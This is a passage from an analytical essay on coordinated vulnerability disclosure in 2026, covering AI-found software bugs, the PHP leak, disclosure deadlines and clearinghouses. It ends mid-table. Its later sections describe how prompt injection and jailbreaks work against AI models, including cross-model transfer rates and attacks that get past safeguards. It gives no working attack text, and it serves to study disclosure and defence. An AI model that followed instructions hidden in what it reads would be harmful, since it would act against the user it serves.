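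These finders were all trying to get bugs fixed, but the case for a shorter window depends on whether attackers are finding the same bugs. The evidence on that is mixed. More than 100,000 vulnerabilities were newly catalogued in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck figures quoted by ITPro. Yet Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of vulnerabilities attackers exploited was not growing from year to year. If attackers were rediscovering secret vulnerabilities on a large scale, that number should have risen.

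It might still rise. Garrity's figures cover the first half of 2026, and researchers often discover zero-day attacks months after they begin. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Google's threat researchers reported an exposed server containing tools that an attacker had built to find vulnerabilities and turn them into exploits, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Project Zero and Anthropic are therefore acting partly on a forecast. That is reasonable because suppliers need time to change how they work, but the evidence for the forecast is much weaker than the evidence that AI finds more bugs.

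### Whether maintainers can keep up

A shorter window helps only if suppliers can patch the flaw within it. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the vulnerabilities that its Claude models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, the dashboard listed 5,087 reports to 680 projects, and Anthropic knew that 629 of those reports, about 12 per cent, had led to a patch (Anthropic, 2026).

Maintainers probably fix more than one vulnerability in eight, because many of the reports were new. Garrity counted 4,613 findings that Anthropic had added to its register since September, so a large share of the maintainers had had less than 90 days to fix them. Anthropic may also not know about every patch. Maintainers decide not to repair some real bugs, for example because normal use never reaches the faulty code.

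Other reports described no vulnerability, so no patch should be expected for them. Outside security firms had checked 1,862 of the 5,087 reports before Anthropic sent them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in many cases because maintainers had asked for everything, and it warns that these may include false positives. Stenberg received 45 reports for curl. Of the 34 he examined, he found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Curl may be unusual, because so many people have already searched it for flaws.

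The totals are unstable. The number of reports was lower in November than in October because Anthropic found that many were duplicates and stopped counting them. Garrity counted only 217 fixed vulnerabilities using the register, where Anthropic reveals details gradually, and compared them with all 37,966 candidates the models produced. That comparison is unfair to maintainers, who have never heard of most of the candidates. But the dashboard's figure of 629 is too favourable in one respect, because it counts patches that maintainers have released, and many operators will not have installed them.

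The growth in unpatched reports is more informative than the share fixed. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, put that share at 6 per cent, or 97 of 1,596. By November the share had doubled, but the number of reports without a known patch had also grown, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers had released roughly 100 patches a month and received about 700 new reports a month. Assuming all the outstanding reports were real, patching them at that rate would take more than three years, even if no more arrived.

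Critics of the new deadlines have this imbalance in mind. Hutchins warns that maintainers will burn out. Josh Bressers, who works on coordinated disclosure, told ITPro that security teams are "well past the point of being able to 'patch faster'". Garrity complains that Anthropic is shifting the work of sorting real vulnerabilities from false ones onto the maintainers it had promised to help. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys disagrees. He compares the old deadline to a snooze button and points out that attackers never agreed to wait.

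In their model, Arora, Telang and Xu assume that a supplier can choose to patch sooner if delay becomes expensive enough. A large company can do so by hiring programmers, but a volunteer who already spends every free evening on repairs cannot. For that volunteer, a shorter disclosure window means that the flaw is published sooner but not patched sooner.

A longer window does not always help such a volunteer either. Suppose a project can fix ten vulnerabilities a month and receives 30 reports at once. With a 30-day deadline, 20 become public without a patch, while a 90-day deadline gives the project time to fix them all. But if it receives 30 new reports every month, it will eventually miss two-thirds of its deadlines under either policy. The longer window is useful for a sudden burst of reports, such as a project might get the first time somebody runs a new model on its code. If reports keep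 arriving faster than the project can fix them, it needs more people, better reports or reports that include patches.

Anthropic tries to provide some of this. It includes a suggested patch where it can and agrees on a pace with the maintainers before sending many reports to one project. Its new deadlines do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed. If that exemption had covered the reports on the dashboard, most of the 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly would probably have had no deadline. According to Silvanovich's figures, volunteers took no more than 30 days to fix nearly every bug that Project Zero reported in 2026. This suggests that the deadline is realistic for a moderate number of careful reports, but it is little evidence about projects that receive dozens of unchecked ones.

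Pacing the reports keeps flaws secret for longer, because the disclosure window starts only when the supplier receives the report. Anthropic says it has confirmed many bugs that it lacks the capacity to report yet. Maintainers can't fix these bugs, but attackers can rediscover them as easily as reported ones. In mid-2026, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidate bugs at its pace up to then, and he expected other people to find many of them in the meantime. Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 shortens the supplier's part of the secrecy by 60 days, but a vulnerability can easily wait longer than that for the finder to report it.

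## Who is told before the public, and how much

A flaw that waits months for a fix stays secret only if everyone who knows about it keeps quiet. The supplier can rarely keep it to itself, because it often needs help from distributors, hosting companies and security firms. The practical answer to partial rivalry is therefore temporary exclusion, in which the supplier tells only the people who can protect others until the fix is ready. It has to decide separately who hears early and how much detail each of them gets. A hosting company may need to know that a patch will arrive on Wednesday but not which line of code is wrong.

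### Levels of detail

The table runs from the least detail to the most.

| What people learn | Use to defenders | Use to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A hash commitment, which is a kind of fingerprint of a secret record | They can later check the finder's account | Almost none |
| That a product has a flaw, or that a fix is due on a certain date | They can find the machines at risk and plan an update | They know where to search and how long they have |
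| Precautions and signs of an attack | They can shield or watch systems before a fix exists | They learn roughly which part is faulty |
| The fix | They can repair systems | They can compare the old code with the new |
| A technical explanation | They can look for the same mistake elsewhere | They can skip most of the research |
| Working exploit code | They can test whether their protection works | They can attack at once |

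Suppliers sometimes publish precautions before they have a fix. In late October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind most websites, advised operators to switch off one setting because of a flaw. They planned to fix it in their next regular release and postponed the full advisory until then (PHP *News Archive*, 2026). Attackers learned from the warning which feature to examine, but the flaw affected only unusual setups, and operators who had followed PHP's advice on an earlier flaw had already switched the setting off.

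If attackers can turn a fix into an exploit almost at once, as Silvanovich argues, holding back exploit code gives defenders no extra time. The earlier PHP flaws only partly support her argument. People published exploits within hours of the fix, but Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security says in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) that most did not work reliably on real systems.

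### Notices that a flaw exists

Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced each vulnerability within about a week of reporting it. The announcement gives only the supplier, the product, the report date and the deadline. Tim Willis of Project Zero said the team wanted to shorten what he calls the upstream patch gap. Device makers, for example, may take months to add a chip maker's finished fix to their own updates. If they know that somebody has reported a flaw in the chip, they can ask about the fix.

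Willis denied that the notices would help attackers, calling them "an alert, not a blueprint". A single entry does give an attacker very little, but many entries together can show where flaws are concentrated. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero (2026) listed 44 unfixed vulnerabilities still within the deadline, 25 of them in Apple's image codecs, the code that reads picture files. An attacker could reasonably infer that this code is a good place to search, which makes the list an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

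The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) recommends more caution. It advises maintainers to announce only that a security release is coming and when, and never to name the component, symptom or versions, because vague hints "invite people to go looking". Attackers also have less time to act on such a notice, because it comes shortly before the fix, whereas Project Zero's can appear almost three months before one.

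It is unclear how much the notices help defenders. Project Zero's page has a column for the date each fix first reached a user's device, but the entry is "Unknown" for about four-fifths of the closed reports, so the page cannot show whether fixes now reach users sooner.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on suppliers but worried that a notice that omits the severity could cause needless panic, and that Google gains when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products. Ian McKellar, a reader of his blog, replied that half of the vulnerabilities then on the list were in Google's own products. By November 2026, Apple accounted for three-quarters of the open entries, but five of the six overdue ones concerned Google's Android or Pixel phones. Project Zero is therefore willing to embarrass Google, although Google still has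 an interest in exposing flaws in competitors' products.

### Hash commitments

Anthropic reveals less at first. Its public register of findings relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns text of any length into a string of fixed length. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, which produces 128 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find a second text with the same string.

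The procedure has five steps:

1. Anthropic records the details of a finding and calculates their hash.
2. It publishes the hash with a date and keeps the details secret.
3. After telling the maintainer, it adds the severity and the date of discovery.
4. When the disclosure window closes, it reveals the project and the type of bug.
5. Anyone can then hash the published details and compare the result with the original string.

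If the strings match, Anthropic has not changed the record since it published the hash. An attacker could uncover a very short record, such as a project name and a type of bug, by hashing millions of guesses until one matched. Adding a long random string to the record prevents this.

A matching hash does not prove that the bug is real, nor does it prove the date by itself. The date in the register comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so a sceptic needs an old copy of the page. Anthropic keeps withdrawn entries in the register, marked as such, which makes it harder to drop an embarrassing finding unnoticed.

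Anthropic's register gives a bug's severity but withholds the product's name, the reverse of Project Zero's practice. Without the name, operators can't use an entry to protect their systems, and attackers don't know where to search. The register's main use is to let outsiders check up on Anthropic, as Garrity did when he counted its overdue findings.

### The PHP leak

A much larger group knew about the PHP flaws before the public did. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a way for a stranger to run code on a web server through PHP. OpenAI's researchers independently found the same cause, and another firm, Wiz, reported its own findings on 24 August, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*. The repair took two months because it required major changes to PHP's core, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical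 PHP flaws* (2026). Before the release, the PHP project gave distributors the patches so they could prepare their own packages.

The flaw stayed secret until the last few days. The table combines the PHP Foundation's account, relayed in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), with Amazon's observations, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

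| Time in October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17th | Somebody tries to exploit the flaws on an Amazon honeypot |
| 20th, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread online |
| 20th, 19:30 | PHP announces the release and moves it forward by a day |
| 20th, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21st, about 02:00 | New exploits begin to reach Amazon's honeypots |
| 21st, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software security firm, publishes packages with the fix |
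| 21st, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

One of the first leaks came from a self-employed consultant with no connection to the project. He apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her contact had told her the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. He had posted the CVE numbers and claimed that the flaws let attackers take over servers and affected versions back to PHP 5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*.

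The PHP Foundation criticised Chainguard because attackers could analyse its packages while most users still had no fix. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had consulted several researchers and had released the fix to everyone, not just to customers. His defence is partly persuasive, since exploits had reached Amazon's honeypots more than five hours earlier. But anyone who got PHP from another distributor faced the extra risk and could not yet install that distributor's fix.

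None of these leaks explains the attempt on 17 October, and Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Someone told before the public may have leaked them without being noticed, or the attacker may have found them independently.

The traffic-filtering company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the release and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. The total later reached millions. But three weeks afterwards there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026), partly because the flaws were hard to exploit on real systems.

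The early notice clearly helped. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) shows that Ubuntu, Debian, Alpine and Red Hat all had repaired packages by 22 October, though one of Red Hat's versions still lacked a fix. If the distributors had first heard of the flaws on the 21st, they would have had to start this work during the attacks.

### OpenAI's five-stage plan

After the PHP response, OpenAI proposed a procedure for critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes its five stages:

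1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also use AI models to search for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, and a security firm might write filters that block attacks.
3. The responders inform governments. For PHP, these included CISA, the White House and international partners.
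4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, hosting providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help operators install the fix.

Early access depends on how much an organisation can do to protect others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. OpenAI wants the maintainers to make the final decision and to treat comparable organisations alike. Each participant receives only what its job requires, which may be a working exploit or a list of signs of an attack.

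In the formula for telling one more party, an organisation's ability to protect others largely determines B, the protection it adds, and its handling of secrets affects p, the added chance that attackers get the flaw. The time an organisation needs is not in the formula, but it affects how early the organisation must be told. A distributor that needs two weeks to adapt a patch gains little from a day's notice, while a firm that only has to switch on a filter can wait until the last day.

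The responders would reconsider the schedule in any of four situations:

- attackers exploit the flaw;
- details leak;
- a public patch reveals the flaw;
- work on the fix stalls and users face more risk as a result.

The first two conditions match those under which PHP had reserved the right to release early. They work only if somebody notices in time, and Amazon reported the 17 October attempt after the release. The condition about stalled work gives outsiders some protection against an endless embargo, but it doesn't specify a number of days. OpenAI has asked maintainers and researchers how long the window should be and how to weigh the benefits of telling many people early against the risk of a leak.

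If governments learn of a flaw before most operators, a cybersecurity agency can warn hospitals and power companies, but other parts of the same government may want to use the flaw for spying, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. The criterion about sensitive information does not address this risk, because a recipient can keep the flaw secret while using it.

### The chance of a leak

If each recipient has the same chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is

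P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where

- P is the chance that at least one recipient leaks;
- q is the chance that any one recipient leaks before the fix is out;
- n is the number of recipients.

| Chance that one recipient leaks | 10 recipients | 100 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1% | 10% |
| 1 per cent | 10% | 63% |
| 5 per cent | 40% | 99% |

These values of q are invented, and the formula assumes that recipients leak independently. In practice, recipients may all misread the same unclear instructions. Leaks then tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one is lower than the table shows for the same average q.

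Undercounting the people who know is probably a bigger error. If each of 100 recipients tells two others, 300 people know, and if each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 95 per cent. The consultant who posted about PHP was such an indirect recipient. To limit this spread, security teams label messages under the Traffic Light Protocol, which dates from 1999 and sets out who may pass information to whom. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* acknowledges that the labels are not legally binding and depend on recipients' restraint. The labels also fail if someone passes on the information without them.

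A supplier can lower the risk of a leak by telling most recipients late. Suppose each recipient has a 0.25 per cent chance of leaking the flaw in any given week. If 100 recipients learn of it eight weeks before the fix, the chance of a leak is more than 86 per cent. If ten learn of it eight weeks before and the other 90 only one week before, the chance is about 35 per cent. A late leak also does less harm. PHP responded to the leak of 20 October by releasing a nearly finished fix a day early, which it could not have done in August.

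If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the first adds one percentage point to the risk of a leak and the hundredth adds about 0.4, because one of the other 99 has probably leaked already. A supplier that has told 99 large companies therefore gains little secrecy by refusing to tell a small one.

### The people left out

Most PHP users first heard of the flaws from the leaks or from the notice of 20 October, which gave them less than a day before the release. The notice included the date and severity but not the affected versions. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) suggested using the time to list every machine that runs PHP, ask hosting providers about their plans and look for unsupported versions.

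A day was too short for many operators. Nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026), although distributors still patched some of these. The British cybersecurity centre advised operators who could not patch to take their systems offline. ITPro reports that London's Metropolitan Police and several Dutch government services did so as a precaution, and that Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website carrying its own guidance. An earlier warning would have helped these operators prepare but also given attackers more time to search for the flaw.

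Users also could not judge how well the supplier was doing. A small group of PHP maintainers had known about the underlying memory problem since 2024, but work on it "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months". The delay is understandable, since they had not known how anyone could exploit the problem and the PHP Foundation has only one full-time employee, but a company choosing software would still have wanted to know about the delay. The foundation later published an account of its mistakes, as Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports, but by then companies already depended on PHP.

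### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives about 50 large companies and operators of critical infrastructure access to its Mythos model to find software flaws. At first, the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz reports that partners had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and thought attackers might target known participants.

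The rule limited how many people knew about a flaw, but it could also stop a partner from warning others. If a large bank found a flaw in a program that hundreds of small banks used, the small banks would have to wait to hear from the program's supplier. Congressman Josh Gottheimer argued in a letter to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. Partners must still allow reasonable time for patches and withhold details that attackers could use, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

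Sharing is optional, so a small bank still depends on a partner's goodwill, though some American banks pass findings on to community and regional banks. A small bank that hears of a flaw is better off than one that does not, so it is hard to accept The Next Web's claim that the gap between insiders and outsiders is growing under the new rules. The publication is right that the change does not widen access to Mythos itself. Outsiders may learn what partners found in shared software, but they cannot use the model to search their own software.

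### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government has created a central body that could decide more evenly who hears of a flaw. Gold Eagle, which the White House set up under Executive Order 14409, is a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI finds. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, and companies take part voluntarily. According to Mondaq, its staff are meant to

- coordinate searches, so that several organisations do not scan the same software;
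- check reports and remove duplicates;
- decide which flaws are most urgent;
- get verified information and patches to suppliers, operators and government agencies faster.

Gold Eagle passes vulnerabilities to suppliers through CISA's platform VINCE. People with ordinary vulnerability reports should keep submitting them directly through VINCE, and victims of an attack should use the existing incident channels.

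A central body can do some of this better than the finders. A clearinghouse that receives reports from two companies can tell when they have found the same bug, even if they keep their findings secret from each other, so the maintainer has to read only one report. It could also warn small operators whom no AI company would think to include. These are still intentions, and Mondaq gives no figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled or how quickly suppliers fixed them.

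Legal concerns may make companies hesitant to take part. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Mondaq advises companies to check whether the Act covers the sharing and, if not, to look for protection in the terms of participation.

Gold Eagle also concentrates the risk of a leak. If 1,000 finders each hold one secret flaw, a thief who breaks into one finder's systems gets only that flaw, but if they all send full reports to the same database, a single break-in could expose all 1,000. Its managers could reduce the danger by deleting technical details once a supplier has them and by telling most participants only what precautions to take. They have reason to be careful, because CISA's own passwords were exposed.

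## How flaws in AI models differ from software bugs

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) rests on five assumptions about a flaw:

1. The finder and the supplier can recognise and reproduce it.
2. One supplier owns it.
3. A fix exists.
4. The fix reaches every copy.
5. Publication is safe afterwards.

Ordinary software sometimes violates the assumptions behind coordinated disclosure, though AI models do so more often. Meltdown and Spectre affected chips from several makers, and criminals were still using EternalBlue months after the patch. The 2023 curl memory error is more typical of software bugs. Anyone could trigger it in the affected releases, one project maintained the code, and the patch removed the error for everyone who installed it.

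### One wrong answer may prove nothing

A faulty line of code is either in a program or not, but an AI model usually picks its words partly at random, and people expect it to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues therefore write that models do not have distinct exploited and non-exploited states.

Suppose a developer claims that its medical chatbot gives a wrong dose in one answer out of 1,000. A user who sees one wrong dose has no evidence against the claim. If a tester asks 1,000 questions and gets five or more wrong doses, the claim looks doubtful, because a chatbot with that error rate would give so many in only about 0.4 per cent of such tests. But if 1,000 people each run the same test and only those who get five or more wrong doses report them, the developer can expect about four reports even if its claim is true. To judge a report, the developer needs to know how the finder chose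 the questions and how many answers were right.

Cattell and colleagues warn that developers may also abuse this uncertainty by rejecting valid reports on the basis of error rates that no outsider can check. They add that some outputs are unacceptable even once. For example, a single case of a chatbot printing a stranger's medical record is enough to show a flaw.

Attacks on AI models are also hard to reproduce. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and a model that reads it follows them as if they came from its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers later repeated 2,679 of the successful attacks, and many failed even on the model they had originally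 worked on. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

If an attack works half the time, a supplier that tries it once has an even chance of wrongly dismissing the report. Trying it five times would reduce that chance to about 3 per cent. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts and successes. It also gives the date, because the developer of a hosted model may change the model without telling anyone.

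### One flaw in many developers' models

Software suppliers usually share a vulnerability because they use the same component, and each supplier can check whether its software includes that component. AI developers train their models separately, but one attack often works on several of them. The flaw that such an attack exploits is called transferable, and nobody can tell which models have it without testing them.

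Dziemian and colleagues found that whether an attack works on other models depends on which model it first beat. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL almost never worked on Opus 4.5, though they worked 25 to 64 per cent of the time on other weak models. The researchers think that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits something basic in how models learn to follow instructions. The figures may be too high because participants could adapt attacks that worked on one model for use on the rest. The sample of 44 attacks is also small. Still, a finder who beats a strong model should assume that weaker ones are vulnerable too.

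A report to a single developer can then endanger the other developers' users. Suppose four developers each serve a quarter of all users, and attackers would cause 4 million dollars of damage if nobody fixed a certain flaw (these numbers are invented too). There is a 10 per cent chance that attackers will find the flaw on their own. If the finder tells one developer, and that developer protects its users at once, their expected losses fall by 10 per cent of 1 million, or 100,000 dollars. If the report also raises the chance that attackers get the flaw by two percentage points, the other users' expected losses rise by 2 per cent of 3 million, or 60,000 dollars. The report reduces total expected losses by 40,000 dollars, but it leaves the other three developers' users at greater risk, so the finder should tell all four developers at about the same time.

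Longpre and colleagues report that recipients of AI flaw reports do not share them with other groups by default, so the finder has to contact each developer separately. Researchers had repeatedly asked Longpre's team where to report flaws that involved several developers.

The competition's organisers faced the same problem when disclosing thousands of attacks. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. They published only 95, which had worked on Qwen but on no closed model.

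This limited the harm from publication but left two gaps. A developer with a weaker model did not receive attacks that had beaten only a competitor's stronger model, although these were likely to work on its own. The published attacks could also still help someone attack a product built on Qwen, so the organisers protected Qwen's users less well than the closed models' users.

### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

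Security specialists often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a stranger's text as a command. Programmers can completely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the stranger's text separately, so that the database never runs the text.

AI models have no such separation between instructions and data, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text before it. Developers can mark some of that text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but the model has no built-in boundary between data and instructions. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He advises organisations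 to treat it as a remaining risk and to avoid language models where they cannot tolerate that risk.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams that target people. Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem" when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. In May 2026, Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from four other countries advised organisations to use AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Australian centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists prompt injection among the weaknesses that agents inherit from language models.

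Retraining a model makes a flaw harder to exploit but does not remove it. OpenAI built an AI attacker that searches for prompt injections, and trains its browser agent to ignore the ones that succeed. The agent becomes less likely to obey similar texts, but an attacker can write one that differs from all the training examples. In the competition, successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, so participants did not seem to be running out of attacks that worked.

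Developers add safeguards around the model, such as filters that scan incoming text. Anthropic reported that improved safeguards cut the success rate of its own test attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent, but said that even 1 per cent was a meaningful risk.

A low failure rate can be misleading because attackers can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which a strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the last two figures would be 38 and 99 per cent. The model therefore resisted some attacks however often the attacker repeated them, but repeated attempts still made success much more likely.

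Defences against prompt injection improved in 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with its safeguards on, compared with 3.7 per cent without them. On a wider Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test. He maintains that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

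The browser result is impressive, but zero failures in 129 scenarios would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, even if the scenarios were a random sample. Anthropic's safeguards may also work less well elsewhere. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports researcher Johann Rehberger's claim that one of his attacks gets past the safeguards in Anthropic's coding agent 80 per cent of the time.

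The software developer Simon Willison (2025) rejects the argument that an imperfect fix is acceptable because no security fix is perfect. He points out that the fix for SQL injection works every time if the programmer applies it correctly, and that databases would be unsafe if it worked only 99 per cent of the time. He is right that reducing successful attacks is not the same as fixing the flaw, but a reduction is still worth having because it prevents some attacks and makes others harder.

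Operators can also limit the damage without changing the model. David C repeats a rule that Willison and another developer worked out on social media: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that reads a stranger's email could then not send the user's files anywhere, even if hidden instructions in the email tricked it into trying.

### Hosted models and open-weight copies

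The developer of a hosted model can change it for every customer at once, as OpenAI did for its Atlas browser in December 2025, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model.

Old copies of ordinary software survive too, but the operator of a web server normally wants the patch, because the flaw endangers the operator's own machine. AI models differ most clearly when the flaw lets people get a model's help with something its developer forbids, such as planning an attack. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it wants the flawed version and will keep it, so for this kind of flaw the share of unfixed copies, u, never falls to zero.

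Flaw reports are easier to check for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The old version of an open-weight model remains available, so anyone can repeat the finder's tests on exactly the same model years later. A hosted model is easier to fix, but its old version disappears.

Attackers have the same access. They can develop an attack on a downloaded model without its developer seeing their requests, then try it on a hosted one. The competition suggests that this rarely works against the strongest models, but a weaker hosted model has less protection.

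### Publishing after a partial fix

Knowledge of a software vulnerability is no longer rival once every machine has the patch. If an AI developer's fix blocks most but not all versions of an attack, publishing the original still helps attackers look for versions that the fix doesn't block. They may also be able to use the original unchanged on another developer's model.

Disclosing a kind of attack is different from disclosing a particular working example. People coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, and every serious attacker has heard of it, so explaining it again does almost no harm and may persuade an operator to restrict an agent's access. But knowledge of a text that reliably defeats a current model is still rival. Dziemian and colleagues made this distinction when they described the most widely effective attacks in outline and kept most of the working texts private.

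Withholding attacks prevents other researchers from testing new defences against them, and developers may then claim more than they can prove. The competition's organisers partly address this by running such tests on request, but everyone then depends on the organisers.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument

People had already debated whether the disclosure norms for software suit AI. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics of the decision also drew on computer security. Rowan Zellers, whose team built the fake-news generator Grover, argued that attackers could build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher of Salesforce compared such models to the tools that security researchers share. Aaron Gokaslan, who had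 replicated GPT-2 with a fellow student, pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that neither side could take its rules from software. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on several factors that differ between fields. They were discussing AI research that people might misuse, such as a better text generator. Flaws in deployed models are different, so each factor needs to be reconsidered for them.

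The first is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think that software vulnerabilities are easier to find than scientific discoveries, so publishing a vulnerability gives attackers less knowledge that they would not have gained otherwise. They respond to arguments like Gokaslan's that one should consider all possible wrongdoers, not only the most capable, because two talented students can replicate a model that most criminals could not. They also reject the argument that somebody else will soon publish, because everyone could make it. They think a researcher should ask what decision the whole field ought to make.

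On this factor, flaws in deployed models resemble software vulnerabilities. Hundreds of competitors found thousands of working attacks in three weeks. The most widely effective attacks may be rarer. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of these attacks based on similar wording, and in four of the groups, all the attacks came from one participant. But grouping attacks by wording tends to put one person's work together.

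Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Publication most helps those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. For a research paper this zone may be narrow, because turning the paper into a tool takes expertise and computing power. A working prompt injection is text that anyone can copy, so the zone includes nearly everyone who could not have written it, which makes publishing the text riskier than publishing a paper about it.

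Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. Zellers's team found that once a detector had filtered out the obvious articles generated by Grover, the rest were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as one reason not to make detectors freely available. The same concern applies to prompt-injection filters, because an attacker with a copy of the filter can revise a text until it passes.

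Defenders may already know about a flaw before someone publishes it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the defenders are often large technology companies with many researchers. The AI system OpenAI uses to attack its models in testing can see the target model's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot. It found strategies that neither the company's human testers nor outside reports had mentioned. However, Anthropic said in late 2025 that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. Outside reports are probably still useful, but an AI developer may need them less than a small software project does.

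Publishing a flaw can also lead more people to work on a solution. Anyone can propose a patch for open-source software or experiment with an open-weight model, but only the developer can retrain a hosted model. Outsiders can still design safer products around a hosted model.

The most important factor for Shevlane and Dafoe is whether an effective solution exists. A software patch often takes a few weeks and removes the vulnerability completely. AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. In their example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The trick worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody wants to give up. Prompt injection also supports their argument, though its cause lies in how language models work rather than in social habits.

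Finally, somebody has to deliver the fix. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast website flaws, which the owner can fix for everyone immediately, with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. Building owners could remove that weakness only by replacing their locks. The provider of a hosted model can likewise fix it for all users at once, but people running their own copies of an open-weight model have to replace them.

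Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does. The case is more mixed for flaws in deployed models. Attackers can easily find these flaws and developers can quickly update hosted models, which favours disclosure, but the lack of complete fixes favours withholding details. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the other benefits of openness, including letting outsiders hold developers to account. This omission matters more for flaws than for research, because customers choose products partly by how safe they are.

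### Three disclosure timelines

Three well-known cases show how finders have applied software's customs to AI. All of them involved hosted systems.

| Case | Private report | Publication | Interval | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data from ChatGPT | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | 90 days | Blocking one kind of request |
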